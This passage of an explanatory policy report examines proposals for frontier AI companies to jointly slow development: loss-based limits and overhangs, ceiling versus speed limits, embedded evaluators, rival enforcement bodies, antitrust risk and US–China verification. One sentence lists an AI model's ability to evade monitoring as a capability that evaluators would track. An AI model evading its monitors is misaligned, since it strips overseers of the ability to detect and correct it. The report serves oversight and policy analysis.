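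Losses are also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one divides it into 100 fragments and the other into 125, their average losses per fragment are 0.70 and 0.56. An auditor could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared test set, which would also solve the problem that each company now uses its own code.

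A harder problem is that a limit on loss doesn't stop companies from finding better algorithms. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. A company that broke the limit after a year could apply a year's discoveries at once, and a thief could use them without having joined the agreement. In the repeated game, q therefore rises the longer the limit lasts. Restraint may hold at first and fail later, and developers who expect this have less reason to hold back now.

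Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and would support it more strongly if it also limited algorithmic progress. They argue that a delay does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They expect people to notice the worst cases of gaming and improve the standard. Mowshowitz also thinks loss is useful, though he says it leaves out at least half of what matters.

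Developers will also disagree about the form of a limit, because different forms favour different companies. Suppose a leader is at 174 on the capability index and a follower at 164, both gaining 14 points a year. With a ceiling at 180, the leader stops after five months and the follower catches up nine months later. If a speed limit instead holds both to 7 points a year, the leader stays 10 points ahead and its time lead doubles from about 9 months to 17. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company was already winning the race when he called for pacing. A ceiling would address part of that concern, since the leader would give up the most under it.

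### Who would check

Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators, outsiders who have ongoing access to a company much like its employees do. They would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and calls on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

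Evaluators inside a company could spot a breach long before rivals learned of it from a release, but they would need more than one measure. Anthropic proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Kaplan adds general capability and the ability to evade monitoring. Data on compute could help evaluators tell whether a developer that has stopped pretraining has moved its chips to reinforcement learning.

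Verifying a safety commitment is difficult because evidence that a company is keeping its promise may also help its rivals catch up. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's October assessment for this reason, although METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended significantly on it. If rivals made a commitment to each other, evaluators could see everything and publish only a verdict. The rivals would then have to trust the evaluators' competence and independence, which is harder if the company under inspection chooses them.

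The heads of the three leading companies have each proposed a different authority to enforce the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could block a release immediately. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of selling a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries and control access to frontier models and markets. All three bodies could penalize a cheater in ways that rivals couldn't, though Hassabis's would have little power while its reviews remained voluntary.

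The government has so far chosen a lighter approach. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Audits could become a basis for verification, but a voluntary accord carries no penalty for companies that break it.

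### Competition law

Economists use the same repeated game to explain how cartels keep prices high. Cartels and safety agreements both need their members to watch one another and punish cheating, so a well-designed safety agreement can look much like an illegal cartel.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group, and Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause as one of them.

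He applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, which stop developing similar models. They investigate the danger and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| How the pause works | Legal risk, according to Felstead | Likely strength of the commitment |
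|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low | Weak, because each can resume at any time |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate, since one company's failed test still stops another's work | Stronger, if the auditor can detect breaches |
| The companies sign a formal agreement | High | Strong, if it includes verification and penalties |
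| A law requires the pause | Low | Strongest, if the government enforces it |

Safety might not be an accepted defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI companies because a catastrophe would harm people who never bought their products. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Even if federal officials promised not to prosecute, states and private plaintiffs could still sue.

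On 12 September, Anthropic's Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies on 18 September, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an agreement exists, because public expressions of support contain no binding terms, but the suit gives the companies' lawyers another reason to discourage detailed talks.

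Amodei had asked the government to mediate such talks or at least make them possible, but the response was cool. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. He was speaking for himself and didn't name Anthropic. The companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, a bid the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

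Companies have options short of an antitrust exemption. They can already ask the Justice Department to review a proposed arrangement or the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the experts, so its survey is only a rough guide to professional opinion. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

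Agreements to share test results or safety methods are much easier to defend than agreements to delay products. But if one developer can pull away, sharing safety methods won't remove its temptation to race. Felstead thinks a legal duty to stop at specified capability thresholds would be the cleanest solution, because developers who obey a law aren't conspiring, but he considers it the least likely in the near term.

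### Agreement between the United States and China

An American law would not cover Chinese developers, whose models have trailed by about seven months on average. If American companies stopped at a ceiling and Chinese companies kept up their pace, the Chinese companies would catch up in about seven months. It might take them longer, because followers learn partly from the leaders' new releases. The United States could therefore pause briefly without China, but a long pause would either give up the lead or need China's agreement.

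Amodei wants the United States to seek that agreement while keeping its export controls on chips. This could make China less willing to keep a deal, since it would be accepting limits while behind. Suppose the follower gets only 1.2 a round from restraint instead of 3, while the other payoffs in the repeated game stay the same. Restraint is then worth 12 to the follower, open racing 10 and cheating 14. The follower would therefore sign the deal rather than race openly, but then cheat because cheating is worth the most.

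But chip controls could also make cheating less rewarding. If a chip shortage limited the follower's gain from a round of cheating to 2.5, cheating would be worth 11.5 and restraint would hold. The controls therefore help an agreement if they reduce China's gain from breaking it more than its gain from keeping it. A deal could also offer China something in return, such as access to chips under inspection, though China could use those chips to cheat if the inspections failed.

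Verification is harder between countries than between companies. Each government would have to let inspectors the other trusts into some of its most valuable laboratories, and would worry about theft as well as cheating. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack or a broken promise, but it can't show whether either is secretly training a more capable model.
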